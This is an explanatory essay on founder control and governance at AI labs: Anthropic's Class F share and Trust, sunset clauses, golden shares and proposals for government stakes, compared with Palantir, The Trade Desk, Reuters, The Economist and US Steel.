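The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the founders' three seats. Anthropic had not named the third director when Reuters described the plan in September, in a story The Jerusalem Post published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

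That third seat used to belong to investors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, holders of common stock elected the two Amodeis, holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust had its four seats. The listing moved the investors' seat into the general vote, where Founder LLC has the majority.

Four founders who agree can also defeat any shareholder proposal and block a charter amendment, since nobody else can assemble a majority of the outstanding votes. They cannot pass an amendment alone, because the board has to propose it first and the Trust elects most of the board. Unlike Musk's stock at SpaceX, the Class F share does not guarantee Dario Amodei's job, because the four directors the Trust elects can dismiss him on their own. However, the founders can overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, according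 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

### What happens as founders leave

*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) notes that any four of the seven founders can direct the share. The number required falls as founders leave. The table also shows how many other founders the Amodei siblings would need to vote with them, if both siblings remain and agree with each other.

| Founders left | Smallest group that directs the share | Allies the Amodeis need | Can a yes-or-no vote tie if everyone votes? |
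|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | No |

A founder's departure can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. If the founders favor a nominee called Orme by four to three, the share votes for Orme. If one of Orme's supporters leaves before the election, the founders are tied at three each and Class A holders decide. If a second supporter leaves, the three opponents outnumber the two remaining supporters, and the full 50.1 percent goes against Orme.

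The rules for ending a founder's membership therefore matter a lot. Most of the seven work for a company that one of them runs. If losing a job also meant losing a vote in Founder LLC, a chief executive could win an argument among the founders by dismissing two of them. If membership continued after a founder left the company, someone who had moved to a competitor might help choose Anthropic's directors. Palantir, SpaceX and other founder-controlled companies face versions of this problem, but it is more serious when control depends on how many founders are on each side.

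*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can confidentially name successors in ranked order. This could prevent a death or resignation from leaving the vote to the remaining founders. It also means that shareholders cannot know who might next have a vote on the Class F share. If a successor counts as a founder for every purpose, the group could stay above three members indefinitely, even after the original seven are gone.

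The siblings matter most when three founders are left. If both Amodeis are among them, two members of one family could direct 50.1 percent of the general vote, and the third founder would matter only when they disagreed. Five of the 35 possible groups of three include both siblings, so the chance of this would be one in seven if every group were equally likely. The real chance may well be higher, since the siblings, as chief executive and president, have more reason than most to stay. With five founders left, ten of the 21 possible groups include both siblings, who would then need one ally to direct the vote.

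No public evidence shows that the Amodeis vote as a bloc. But requiring two people to agree is a weaker check when they are siblings who run the company together, and the arrangement always counts them as two separate people.

The Class F share goes away once there have been fewer than three founders for 90 days. Read literally, the rules would let a single remaining founder direct the share until the 90 days ran out, because that founder would be a majority. If two remained, both would have to agree, or the share would copy the Class A vote. Unless the founders had already dwindled to three, getting down to one that quickly would take a disaster or a mass resignation. Even then, the last founder would control only three board seats, and the Trust would still choose the other four.

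### The staggered board that follows

When the Class F share lapses, Class A holders get the whole general vote, but they do not get quick control of the board. Anthropic will then have a staggered board, in which directors divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story carried by KSL.

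After the lapse, a bidder who bought most of the Class A stock could still elect only three directors. If each sits in a different group, replacing all three would take three annual meetings. The Trust would keep its four seats throughout. The founders' departure would therefore leave the Trust, more than the public, in charge, which is how Mowshowitz reads the filing.

The staggered terms would matter more if the Trust's special stock disappeared as well, a possibility Anthropic's filing also covers. Class A holders could then elect all seven directors, but a bidder would still need two annual meetings to get a majority. That would give the existing board at least a year to find another buyer or change shareholders' minds.

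Staggered boards, in which only some directors are up for election each year, have fallen out of favor. Most large US companies now elect every director annually, which investors like because directors who may soon lose their seats tend to listen to them. Staggered boards were once a popular defense against hostile takeovers because they delay a change of control. That defense is relevant to Anthropic, which has long worried about powerful AI reaching authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands. But the delay would also protect a complacent board from shareholders with a good reason to replace it.

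### Palantir's version

The Information called Anthropic's plan "Palantir-style", after the data-analysis company that went public in 2020. Palantir's three founders, Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and Stephen Cohen, also have a special class of stock, called Class F. A trustee, Wilmington Trust, holds it in a voting trust and votes it as any two of the three instruct. A separate agreement requires most of the founders' other shares to be voted the same way.

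Palantir's Class F stock has a variable number of votes, which raises the founders' combined votes under the agreement to 49.999999 percent of the total. In practice that is enough to win almost any vote, because some other shareholders will agree with the founders and others won't vote.

To keep this power, the Palantir founders must together hold at least 100 million shares, roughly 4 percent of the company. This requirement gives them a reason to care about the share price. The Anthropic founders' control depends mainly on how many of them remain, so they can give away nearly everything they own without losing it, but their rule stops working when the group gets too small.

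Anthropic and Palantir have similar voting rules for their founders, but Anthropic's founders control less. Two people are enough to direct the founders' votes at Palantir, compared with four currently at Anthropic. Palantir also has no equivalent of the Trust, so those two can usually choose the whole board.

### The case for joint control, and the criticisms

Anthropic's filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt them financially, even in the long run. Extra votes for the founders make such decisions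 easier to defend, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the votes are meant to provide insulation from outside shareholders.

The Class F share protects the three board seats that the Trust does not elect and gives the founders control over everything else that shareholders vote on. The founders did not need it to keep investors from taking over the board, because the Trust already elected most of the directors. Without the share, a large fund that disliked the cost of Anthropic's safety work could campaign for three sympathetic directors, who would see the company's internal information and argue the fund's case at every meeting.

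Requiring four people to agree also addresses part of what Sutskever and Brockman feared in 2017. A founder whose intentions change still has to persuade three others, and a bidder who wants to buy the founders' support has to satisfy four people.

Their small financial stake makes the effect of such an offer harder to predict. Once the founders have given away 80 percent of their stock, a decision that costs Anthropic $1 billion will cost the seven of them about $20 million in total. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning, this makes them more likely to spend the company's money on what they personally want. A high price for the company would also tempt them less. Which effect is bigger depends on what the founders want, which the voting rules don't determine.

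Wise mainly objects that the arrangement entrenches the founders. Public shareholders have to trust that the founders are fit for the role, because they cannot vote the founders out of Founder LLC or vote the Class F share away. Anthropic tells Class A holders in the filing that they generally cannot affect a result "regardless of how they vote". The Class F share has no fixed end date, and some of the founders could easily stay for decades. Mowshowitz expects them to largely run the company indefinitely. Daniela Amodei also sits on the board's nominations committee, a post that Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for an independent director. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

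A second weakness is that the seven founders may be too alike to check one another. They left OpenAI together in 2020, some have known each other for more than a decade, and the group has stayed intact since. That history is a reason to trust them to keep to the mission under pressure from investors, but it is weak evidence of whether three of them would oppose a fourth, particularly a chief executive they have followed for years. Four founders who reason in the same way could also make the same mistake. The arrangement is only weeks old, and no contested vote is known to have tested it.

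The founders also decided who counts as a founder. Ben Mann helped develop GPT-3 at OpenAI, has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, and co-leads Anthropic Labs, the company's experimental arm. He is often called a co-founder, as a footnote in the filing acknowledges, but he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say in its vote. Anthropic called him a co-founder in an announcement on October 14, twelve days before the filing. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that the description was still fair and that his role had not changed.

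Mann's exclusion may not be recent, since Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders in 2024. But being classed as a founder rather than an early employee now determines who shares control of the general vote, and public shareholders cannot change who is classed as a founder. If Mann had been an eighth member, the founders would have needed five votes to direct the share, and a four-to-four split would have left the decision to Class A holders.

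## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause is a charter term that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. Usually, each supervoting share turns into an ordinary share with one vote, so the founder keeps the same financial stake but can no longer outvote everyone else with it. Anthropic's Class F share will lapse if too few founders remain, but many founders' extra votes last as long as they keep their shares.

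### Four ways to end special votes

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company run by its co-founder Jeff Green, has had all four common kinds of sunset in its charter. *Extending Dual Class Stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2023) explains how they worked. Berger's law firm represented Green when the company changed the sunsets.

A transfer clause converts supervoting shares into shares with fewer votes when their owner sells them or gives them away. Green's ten-vote Class B shares became one-vote Class A shares when sold, much like Musk's at SpaceX. Such a clause can stop a founder from selling control to a stranger, but it doesn't constrain a founder who keeps the shares.

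A dilution clause applies when the founder's stake gets too small. The Trade Desk's charter converted all ten-vote Class B shares into one-vote Class A shares once Class B fell below 10 percent of all Class A and Class B stock. At exactly 10 percent, Class B carries 52.6 percent of the votes, so conversion would have cut Green's share of the votes from about half to about a tenth.

In 2020, The Trade Desk replaced its dilution clause with a fixed date, December 22, 2025, and a departure clause, which ends special votes when the founder dies or stops running the company. The special votes would end early if the company removed Green as chief executive. But Green held 55 percent of the votes at the time, so he could replace any directors who wanted to remove him.

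### What happened at Twilio

Twilio, a communications software company, promised when it went public in 2016 to end its dual-class structure, and did so in June 2023. The voting stake of Jeff Lawson, its co-founder and chief executive, fell overnight from 21.8 percent to 3.7 percent, according to a blog post, *Why Twilio's Lawson Didn't Have to Cave* (2024). Two activist funds were already demanding changes, and one later urged the board to sell a division or the whole company. Lawson stepped down as chief executive and left the board on January 8, 2024 (Twilio, 2024).

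The Daily Upside's *Twilio CEO Resigns Amid Activist Push* argues that losing the extra votes made Lawson especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but he never had a majority in the period these figures cover, and Twilio's share price had fallen by nearly 90 percent since early 2021, which would put most chief executives' jobs at risk. In 2021, Aaron Levie of Box, a cloud storage company, survived a similar campaign by a fund that owned far more of the company than he did.

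### Who votes on an extension

A founder who wants to keep control past the sunset date can ask shareholders to change it. If the founder's supervoting shares count in that vote, the clause may do little to limit the founder's control.

By March 2020, The Trade Desk's Class B stock had fallen to 11.2 percent of the total because Green was selling shares and the company was issuing new ones to staff. It was on course to reach 10 percent within about a year. A committee of directors negotiated the new terms with Green, and the changes needed two-thirds of all votes and a separate majority of Class A holders (The Trade Desk, 2020). The company adjourned the shareholder meeting for two weeks to keep lobbying, then won with 52 percent of the shares unaffiliated with Green. A Delaware judge later dismissed a lawsuit over the extension because the company had followed a fair process, without deciding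 whether shareholders had got a good deal.

In 2025, the company asked for another ten years, to December 2035. It had already moved its legal home from Delaware to Nevada. A Delaware court ruled that the old charter's two-thirds voting requirement didn't apply to the move, so a simple majority was enough (Hogan Lovells' *Court of Chancery rules that supermajority voting provision did not apply*). In the 2025 vote, Class B holders could use all their votes, and Green had 48.4 percent of the total. *Double Trouble* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) quotes an analyst who called a time limit under such rules "a sunset provision in name only".

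The table shows how much support someone with 48.4 percent of the votes would need from other shareholders under three possible rules, if everyone votes.

| Rule for approving an extension | Support needed from the other votes |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of all votes | About 3% |
| Two-thirds of all votes | About 35% |
| Majority of votes the founder does not hold | More than 50% |

Only the last rule requires most other shareholders to approve an extension. The Investor Coalition for Equal Votes, a group of pension funds and other investors, asks for either a seven-year limit or a vote at least every seven years in which each share class must separately approve keeping the structure.

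Even a separate vote may not show whether shareholders support an extension if the company combines it with something they want. Wise, a British money-transfer company, listed in London in 2021 with Class B shares that carried nine votes each and were due to lose their extra votes after five years. In 2025, it asked shareholders to approve a single package that would move its main listing to New York and extend the extra votes by ten years. Taavet Hinrikus, a co-founder who owned about 5 percent of Wise, said every CEO would like to have special rights forever, according to Banking Dive, and urged shareholders to reject the package.

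More than 90 percent of the Class A vote and 84.6 percent of the Class B vote backed the plan, according to City AM's *Wise shareholders overwhelmingly approve plans to ditch UK primary listing*. Shareholders couldn't vote for the New York listing without also voting for the extension, so the result doesn't show how many wanted both. A High Court judge approved the plan in April 2026, though he called the dispute with Hinrikus "uncomfortable" (Morningstar's *Plans to move Wise primary listing to US approved by High Court*). Wise says its rules cap the votes of its chief executive, Kristo Käärmann, at one fewer than half, so he cannot win a vote without another shareholder's support.

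A company can also prolong a founder's control without changing the sunset clause. Berger and colleagues count Alphabet's nonvoting Class C shares as an extension of its founders' control. The Trade Desk's dilution clause counted only Class A and Class B stock, so the company could have issued any number of new nonvoting shares without affecting the 10 percent test.

### Whether companies do better when special votes end

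In 2018, Robert Jackson, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, spoke against permanent supervoting shares. Olshan's *SEC Commissioner Lends Historical Perspective to Perpetual Dual-Class Stock Debate* recounts that he accepted such shares can help innovative companies grow, but warned that permanent ones would create "corporate royalty". His office had studied 157 companies that went public with dual-class shares over the previous 15 years, 86 with a sunset clause and 71 without. IR Impact's *SEC’s Jackson rejects permanent dual-class stock* (2018) reports that, seven or more years after listing, the companies without a sunset clause traded at a discount to those with one.

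Only companies that had listed by early 2011 could have been public for seven years, so the comparison probably depends on a small part of the sample. Companies also choose whether to have a sunset clause. Founders who expect to keep investors happy may be more willing to accept one, and their companies might have done better anyway.

*The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) covers a longer period, from 1980 to 2019. On average, investors valued dual-class companies more highly than single-class ones at listing, but this premium tended to fade as the companies aged. Roddel (2018), summarizing an earlier version of the study, reports that the premium disappeared after about six years. One possible reason is that insiders' share of the votes increasingly exceeds their share of the profits. But dual-class and single-class companies differ in many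 other ways, and those differences can also change with age.

Studying companies that switched from one structure to the other avoids part of this problem. In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) found about 230 US companies that adopted supervoting shares between 1971 and 2022 and about 350 that abolished them, or unified their shares. They compared 186 of the adoptions and 224 of the unifications with companies that kept their existing structure, using Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Companies that adopted supervoting shares gained 0.21, or 21 cents of market value per dollar of assets, but the gain had almost disappeared ten years later. Companies that unified their shares lost value at first and then recovered.

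Share prices fit the same pattern. When companies that had been public for 12 years or less announced that they were adopting supervoting shares, their stock beat the market by an average of 2.9 percent over about a week. Older companies' stock did 3.5 percentage points worse and slightly trailed the market. When companies announced that they would unify their shares, older companies' stock did better than younger companies' by 5.2 percentage points.

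Kim and colleagues also looked at companies where both classes of stock trade publicly, so the price difference reflects what investors will pay for votes. That difference averaged about 5 percent, and it was 9.6 percentage points higher when companies were in the oldest quarter of the sample than when they were in the youngest. The researchers take this as a sign that controllers get more private benefit from control as their companies age.

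In a separate study of companies that voluntarily unified their dual-class shares, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that Tobin's q rose on average. They attribute the rise mainly to better governance, but suspect that some controlling shareholders used the good publicity to sell their own shares at inflated prices.

Founders usually choose when to give up their votes, which makes both studies of unification hard to interpret. If a founder unifies after learning that growth is about to slow, unification might appear to cause a fall in value that the slowdown caused. Kim and colleagues found that companies that unified and those that didn't had followed similar trends beforehand. They got similar results after matching companies on size and other characteristics, and after excluding cases where a founder or family member left around the same time. These checks help, but they can't rule out that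 founders acted on information only they had.

A date set years in advance should reduce the problem, since the founder can't choose the timing. Among companies with sunset clauses, Kim and colleagues found that unifying the share classes had no clear effect on value. They argue that founders who expect to lose control put less effort into the company from the start, so there is less to lose when their control ends. It's also possible that investors had known about the clause for years and the share price already reflected it.

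### The dispute over fixed dates

Bebchuk and Kastiel made the best-known case for expiry in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They argue that the benefits of a founder's control tend to shrink after a company lists, while the drawbacks tend to grow. A founder who was the best person to lead the company when it listed may not be 20 years later. They propose that the founder's control expire after 10 or 15 years unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder extend it.

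The limit has to be in the charter from the beginning because the founder may not want to give up control later, even if doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose a founder owns 5 percent of a company, and equal voting would raise its value by $4 billion. The founder would gain $200 million, but will refuse if control is worth more to them than that, and the other shareholders will miss out on $3.8 billion.

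Fisch and Solomon argue in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that a fixed date is arbitrary. A founder could sell most of their stock in year two or still be the company's best leader in year twelve, and a seven-year clause would treat both the same. They also see a moral hazard, because the clause could encourage the behavior it is supposed to prevent. A founder with one year of control left has a reason to use it, for example by selling the company on terms that suit the founder or committing it to a favorite project that a later board can't easily cancel.

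Passador (2025), in *How Sunset Clauses Can Soften the Negative Effects of Tenure-Based Shareholder Voting*, prefers clauses tied to ownership, so that control declines with "the waning of real economic stakes". Such a clause covers a founder who sells early, but a company can replace it just before it would apply, as The Trade Desk did. These clauses also work badly for founders who plan to give their stock away, as Anthropic's do, because a small stake might then reflect generosity rather than a loss of interest in the company.

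Nobody can argue about whether a fixed date has arrived. An arbitrary date does less harm if unaffiliated shareholders can extend it, because a founder who is still doing well in year seven can ask them for more time. In 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors asked Nasdaq to require a seven-year limit on dual-class share structures, which minority shareholders could extend by up to seven more years. R Street Institute's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* (2019) called a mandatory limit "extremely unwise".

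Berger and colleagues doubt that shareholders would judge each founder on the merits, because many large funds have policies against dual-class shares and would probably vote no. Founders who expect this may insist on a longer term at the outset. Adams and Ferreira add that founders who can't have extra votes at all may raise less money from the public. An AI lab that stayed private for this reason would disclose less.

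### Seven years is a long time in AI

Sunset clauses usually take effect seven or ten years after a company goes public, a date that has little to do with what its AI can do. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so a seven-year sunset would have ended their founders' extra votes in 2011 and 2019, before either company had a modern chatbot. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, so the same sunset would leave their founders in control until 2033.

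A seven-year clause that expired this month would date from December 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3. A ten-year clause would date from 2016, before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2019, no language model could reliably do a research assistant's work. For their 2026 survey, Adams and Ferreira had two Claude models do all the web scraping, matching and filtering for their company database, and checked the results by hand. If AI changes as much by 2033, a founder could make the most important decisions about a lab's technology long before the special voting rights expire.

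A two-year limit would fit the pace of AI better, but it would take away much of what founders want from supervoting shares. Research can easily take longer than two years, and the founder would have to start campaigning for an extension almost immediately. In the data from Kim and colleagues, the gain in value from adopting supervoting shares lasted about five years.

### Ending control when AI reaches a threshold

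A charter could instead end special votes when the lab builds a system with a defined capability. No frontier lab is known to have such a clause. The closest proposal is from Berger and colleagues, who want companies to set the conditions for extending special votes before they go public. Their examples include the founder's continued commitment, the share price and "the development of certain technology". But under their plan, reaching a technical goal could let the founder keep control for longer, which is the opposite of what someone worried about one person controlling very powerful AI would want.

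Delaware law allows a charter to make voting rights depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named person or body. Suppose a charter converts a founder's high-vote shares to ordinary shares once the lab's best model can do 90 percent of the research staff's work without help. Someone would have to choose the tasks, run the tests and decide what counts as help.

The founder gains from delaying the sunset and would have many ways to do it. The lab could put off the final test, submit a weaker model, or stop training just short of the threshold. It could also keep its strongest system for internal use and argue that the clause covers only products. A board elected by the founder would be a poor judge of whether the clause has been triggered.

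An outside panel would be more independent, but it would need access to unreleased models, which the lab controls. If the panel had three members, any two could decide who controls the company. Investors who want the founder gone and a bidder waiting to buy the lab would gain from an early finding, so the panel would face pressure from both.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem because some of Microsoft's contractual rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's board originally had the power to decide this, but in October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement of AGI. The worry was that OpenAI might announce AGI too early because that would limit Microsoft's rights, whereas a founder who would lose special votes once AGI was reached would have a reason to announce it too late.

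Reversing the default would give the founder a reason to have the tests done on time. The founder's votes could be set to expire every year unless the panel certified that all the lab's models, including unreleased ones, were still below the threshold. A lab could still hide a model, but the founder would have to deceive the panel rather than just fail to schedule a test.

Fisch and Solomon's worry about the final months of control would be more serious under a capability clause than under a fixed date. Everyone knows a fixed date in advance, but the founder would probably know before outsiders that a model was close to the threshold. That would give the founder time to sell the company, try to rewrite the charter or use the system while still in charge.

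The clause would also have to specify who takes over. If the lab were an ordinary company, public shareholders would gain control just as its technology became most valuable, and they might accept the highest bid regardless of what the buyer planned to do with the technology. Giving the votes to a body with no financial stake would reduce that risk. Anthropic has part of this arrangement, because the Trust has no expiry date and would keep its four board seats if the founders' Class F share lapsed.

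## Golden shares, ownership caps and the state

A charter can leave a founder's extra votes in place but require someone else's consent for certain decisions from the start, whereas a sunset clause removes the votes later. The usual device is a golden share, often a single share, which carries a veto or special power out of proportion to its economic value. Companies sometimes combine it with a cap on the stock or votes any one holder can have.

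### How a golden share blocks a decision

Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, issues a golden share to a panel of five retired judges. Under the charter, Larkfield cannot merge, move its legal home abroad or sell copies of its models without the panel's written consent. If a buyer offers $20 billion for a copy of the best model and every director and shareholder approves, three of the judges can still block the sale. If Imrie, the chief executive, signs the contract anyway, a court can treat it as void.

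The judges can't dismiss Imrie, choose a director or order Larkfield to do anything. They also have no say over matters that the charter leaves out, so whoever writes it has to guess which decisions will matter in ten years. For example, selling a copy needs their consent but renting one does not, so Larkfield might get much the same result with a 99-year lease.

The charter also needs a rule for what happens when the panel doesn't answer. If 30 days without an answer counts as consent, a distracted panel can lose its veto by accident, but counting it as refusal lets the panel hold up the company by doing nothing.

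The share has its own class vote, so nobody can remove the veto without the judges' agreement. But the judges are free to agree to its removal, waive it for one deal, or surrender the share permanently.

Some golden shares carry emergency votes rather than a veto. Anthropic's Class T share, which is similar to a golden share but privately held, lets its holder elect directors.

### Reuters and the Thomson family

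The trustees of Reuters, the London news agency, waived its protections in exactly the situation those protections were meant to prevent. In 1941, the newspapers that owned Reuters adopted principles to protect its independence in wartime. The first was that Reuters should never pass to "any one interest, group or faction".

When Reuters listed on the stock market in 1984, anyone could buy its shares, so its rules barred any shareholder from holding 15 percent or more. A company run by the trustees also got a single Founders Share, which normally had little effect. If the trustees believed that someone had gained or was seeking control, defined as 30 percent of the votes, the share carried enough votes to decide any shareholder resolution, even against a bidder who owned all the other shares.

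In May 2007, the Canadian company Thomson agreed an £8.7 billion merger with Reuters. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, would own 53 percent of the combined business, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007). This was more than three times Reuters' ownership limit, but the trustees exempted Woodbridge and supported the deal, which AP called a crucial first step toward creating the world's largest financial news provider.

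Pehr Gyllenhammar, who chaired the trustees, argued that the future of Reuters came before the principles, which would mean nothing if the company was too weak to survive alone. Unions at Reuters disagreed. If the trustees could break the limit for the Thomsons, they wrote, "why should anyone in the future pay attention to the remaining trust principles?" (NewsWatch, *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism*, 2007).

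In return, the whole merged company adopted the trustees' principles, which Woodbridge promised to support. By May 2008, Woodbridge had about 54 percent of the votes, according to The Baron's *Thomson family raises its stake* (2008). The next year, Thomson Reuters planned to cancel the original Founders Share as it left the London stock market. Some former staff feared the trustees would lose their power, but the editor-in-chief said they would continue (The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009)).

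They still had a Founders Share in the Canadian parent. Their chairman at the time, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, told The Baron (2013) that he would recommend using it to block any sale of the editorial business. The share may therefore still protect the newsroom, but it did not stop one family from getting a majority of the votes, even though the first principle remains in force with its wording unchanged.

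Trustees at an AI lab could easily face the same choice. If the lab is running out of money for chips and a rich buyer makes an offer, they have to weigh a rule against the survival of the organization it protects, and they can always make Gyllenhammar's argument.

### The Economist's caps

The Economist depends less on its trustees' courage. No shareholder can own more than half of the company or cast more than 20 percent of the votes. Holders of one special class of shares appoint seven of the thirteen directors, and holders of another appoint six. The trustees, who have no financial stake, must approve the choice of editor and chairman and any transfer of those special shares.

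These rules mattered in 2015, when the publisher Pearson sold its half of the company. John Elkann's company Exor raised its stake to 43.4 percent and bought all the special shares that carry the right to appoint six directors, one short of a majority. The voting cap reduced its power further. If the cap applies to votes cast and all the other shareholders vote, Exor can use only about a third of the votes its shares would otherwise carry.

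To keep Exor below half, The Economist's parent company spent £182 million buying back the rest of Pearson's ordinary shares, and sold its London headquarters to help pay for them.

A magazine can afford to turn down money from people who want control, but a frontier lab that spends billions of dollars on computing is much closer to the position of Reuters, whose trustees decided that their company could not. A cap can also fail if several shareholders, each below the limit, secretly act together.

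### Governments as holders

In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government sold many state-owned British companies but kept a special share in some of them, usually to prevent unwelcome takeovers. Its share in the carmaker Jaguar barred any one holder from owning more than 15 percent of the company until the end of 1990. But when Ford wanted to buy Jaguar in 1989, the government gave up this protection 14 months early, and Ford bought the company.

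The European Court of Justice later restricted such shares, because a government veto can discourage investors from other member states. It ruled against Portugal and France in 2002, and against Spain and Britain in 2003. The British case was about BAA, which owned Heathrow airport. The government's special share capped any holder at 15 percent of the votes and gave ministers a veto over selling airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules, which investors could read before they bought. The court rejected this argument because the state had imposed the rules as a public authority.

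Belgium won its case because its energy minister could oppose sales of important gas infrastructure only to protect energy supplies and within a short deadline, and a court could review the decision. By contrast, the French minister could stop an investor from building up a large stake in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and no precise criteria limited that power. The court that decided these cases was protecting investors, but Belgium's conditions would also limit political power somewhat, because a minister who has to give a reason related to gas supplies will find it harder to demand an unrelated favor.

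In China, state investors buy "special management shares", typically 1 percent of a subsidiary plus a seat on its board. In 2021, a company owned by state bodies paid about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000) for 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licenses for the video app Douyin. The state-owned company could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A state fund took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

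The state's one director can't outvote the other two, but a company that needs government licenses has good reason to listen to that director. It would have had good reason to listen to officials even before the state bought a stake. ByteDance and Alibaba both train leading Chinese AI models, although the state's stakes are in their media subsidiaries, not in the parent companies.

### The US Steel share

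Golden shares were almost unheard of in the United States until June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That month, President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion, after President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds. In return, the government got one share of a new type, called Class G. Nippon wanted the government's influence to expire after perhaps three or four years, but US officials insisted that it be permanent, according to The Spokesman-Review.

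The holder can appoint one independent director. The security agreement behind the share is secret, as the law firm Weil points out, but US Steel has published its charter and a summary of the terms. The company needs consent to:

- reduce the investment that Nippon promised, about $11 billion
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home out of the United States
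- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle existing plants, in some circumstances
- make a significant purchase of a competing American business
- restructure through certain mergers
- take certain decisions on trade, labor and foreign suppliers

Any action taken without the required consent is void, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

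The charter gives these powers to Trump by name. While he is president, US Steel needs written consent from him or someone he designates. At other times, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold the power, according to S&P Global. "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock," he wrote to the company in November 2025 (Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). He divided the work between two Commerce Department officials of his choosing, appointing William Kimmitt to exercise the veto and David Shapiro to sit on the board.

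The government used its veto within months. In September 2025, US Steel announced it would close its 800-employee steelworks in Granite City, Illinois. The administration refused consent and the company backed down, according to *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*.

That article defends the share on the grounds that both companies agreed to it and that a veto is more flexible than a fixed ban, because the company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular decision. But Nippon had little choice, since the government could have blocked the whole purchase. The article also argues that a court challenge would probably fail, because the president decides what threatens national security and the law bars courts from reviewing that finding, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. Belgium's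 minister had to satisfy a much stricter standard.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI labs

The Trump administration has since taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. OpenAI joined the discussion in April 2026 by proposing a "Public Wealth Fund" to share the gains from AI. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

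The two best-known plans differ greatly in size. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would claim 50 percent of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, including chipmakers, and make annual payments to all Americans (Wu 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give the public 5 percent (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Altman says this would let Americans share in AI's success. One speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* offered other possible motives, such as pleasing Trump or winning government contracts.

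Trump and Sanders both like the idea of public stakes, and their critics are just as mixed. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control or ownership outright, and The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) appeals to a tradition of keeping government and private industry apart. In *Debatable*, two Republican senators gave different reasons for caution. Mike Rounds doesn't want the government tied to one company when a better one might come along. Josh Hawley would rather break up the big technology companies than have the government own them, though he is open to a sovereign wealth fund.

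*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) warns that a government that profits from AI companies may become reluctant to regulate them, as it says Norway's stakes in oil companies have held back the country's climate policy. This is a real danger for any plan that relies on the same government to restrain the labs. The article favors sharing the money through taxes instead.

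A large government stake would not necessarily bring much control. Suppose SpaceX, which owns xAI, issued enough new shares with one vote each to give the government half of the company's stock. Musk's share of the votes would fall from 82 percent to about 68 percent, and he would still choose five of the eight directors. At Anthropic, the founders would still control the general vote. A golden share worth one dollar could do more to stop a merger at either company, but no American lab has publicly offered one to a government.

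### Whether a state veto moves power to a president

The main objection to a state veto is that it takes power from a founder and gives it to a head of government, who already commands the army and the police. The table shows whether this holds for a lab whose founder has 51 percent of the votes. In the right-hand column, the president can also veto a sale of the company, as with US Steel.

| Decision | No golden share | President's veto over a sale |
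|---|---|---|
| Sell the company | The founder, with a board the founder can replace | The founder and the president |
| Stop a sale | The founder | Either of them |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The founder, through the board | The founder, through the board |
| Command the systems | Whoever has the access | Whoever has the access |

If the founder controls the board, the smallest group that can sell the company grows from one person to two. On paper, then, the objection is wrong about sales, because the president gains the power to veto a sale and the founder keeps all other powers.

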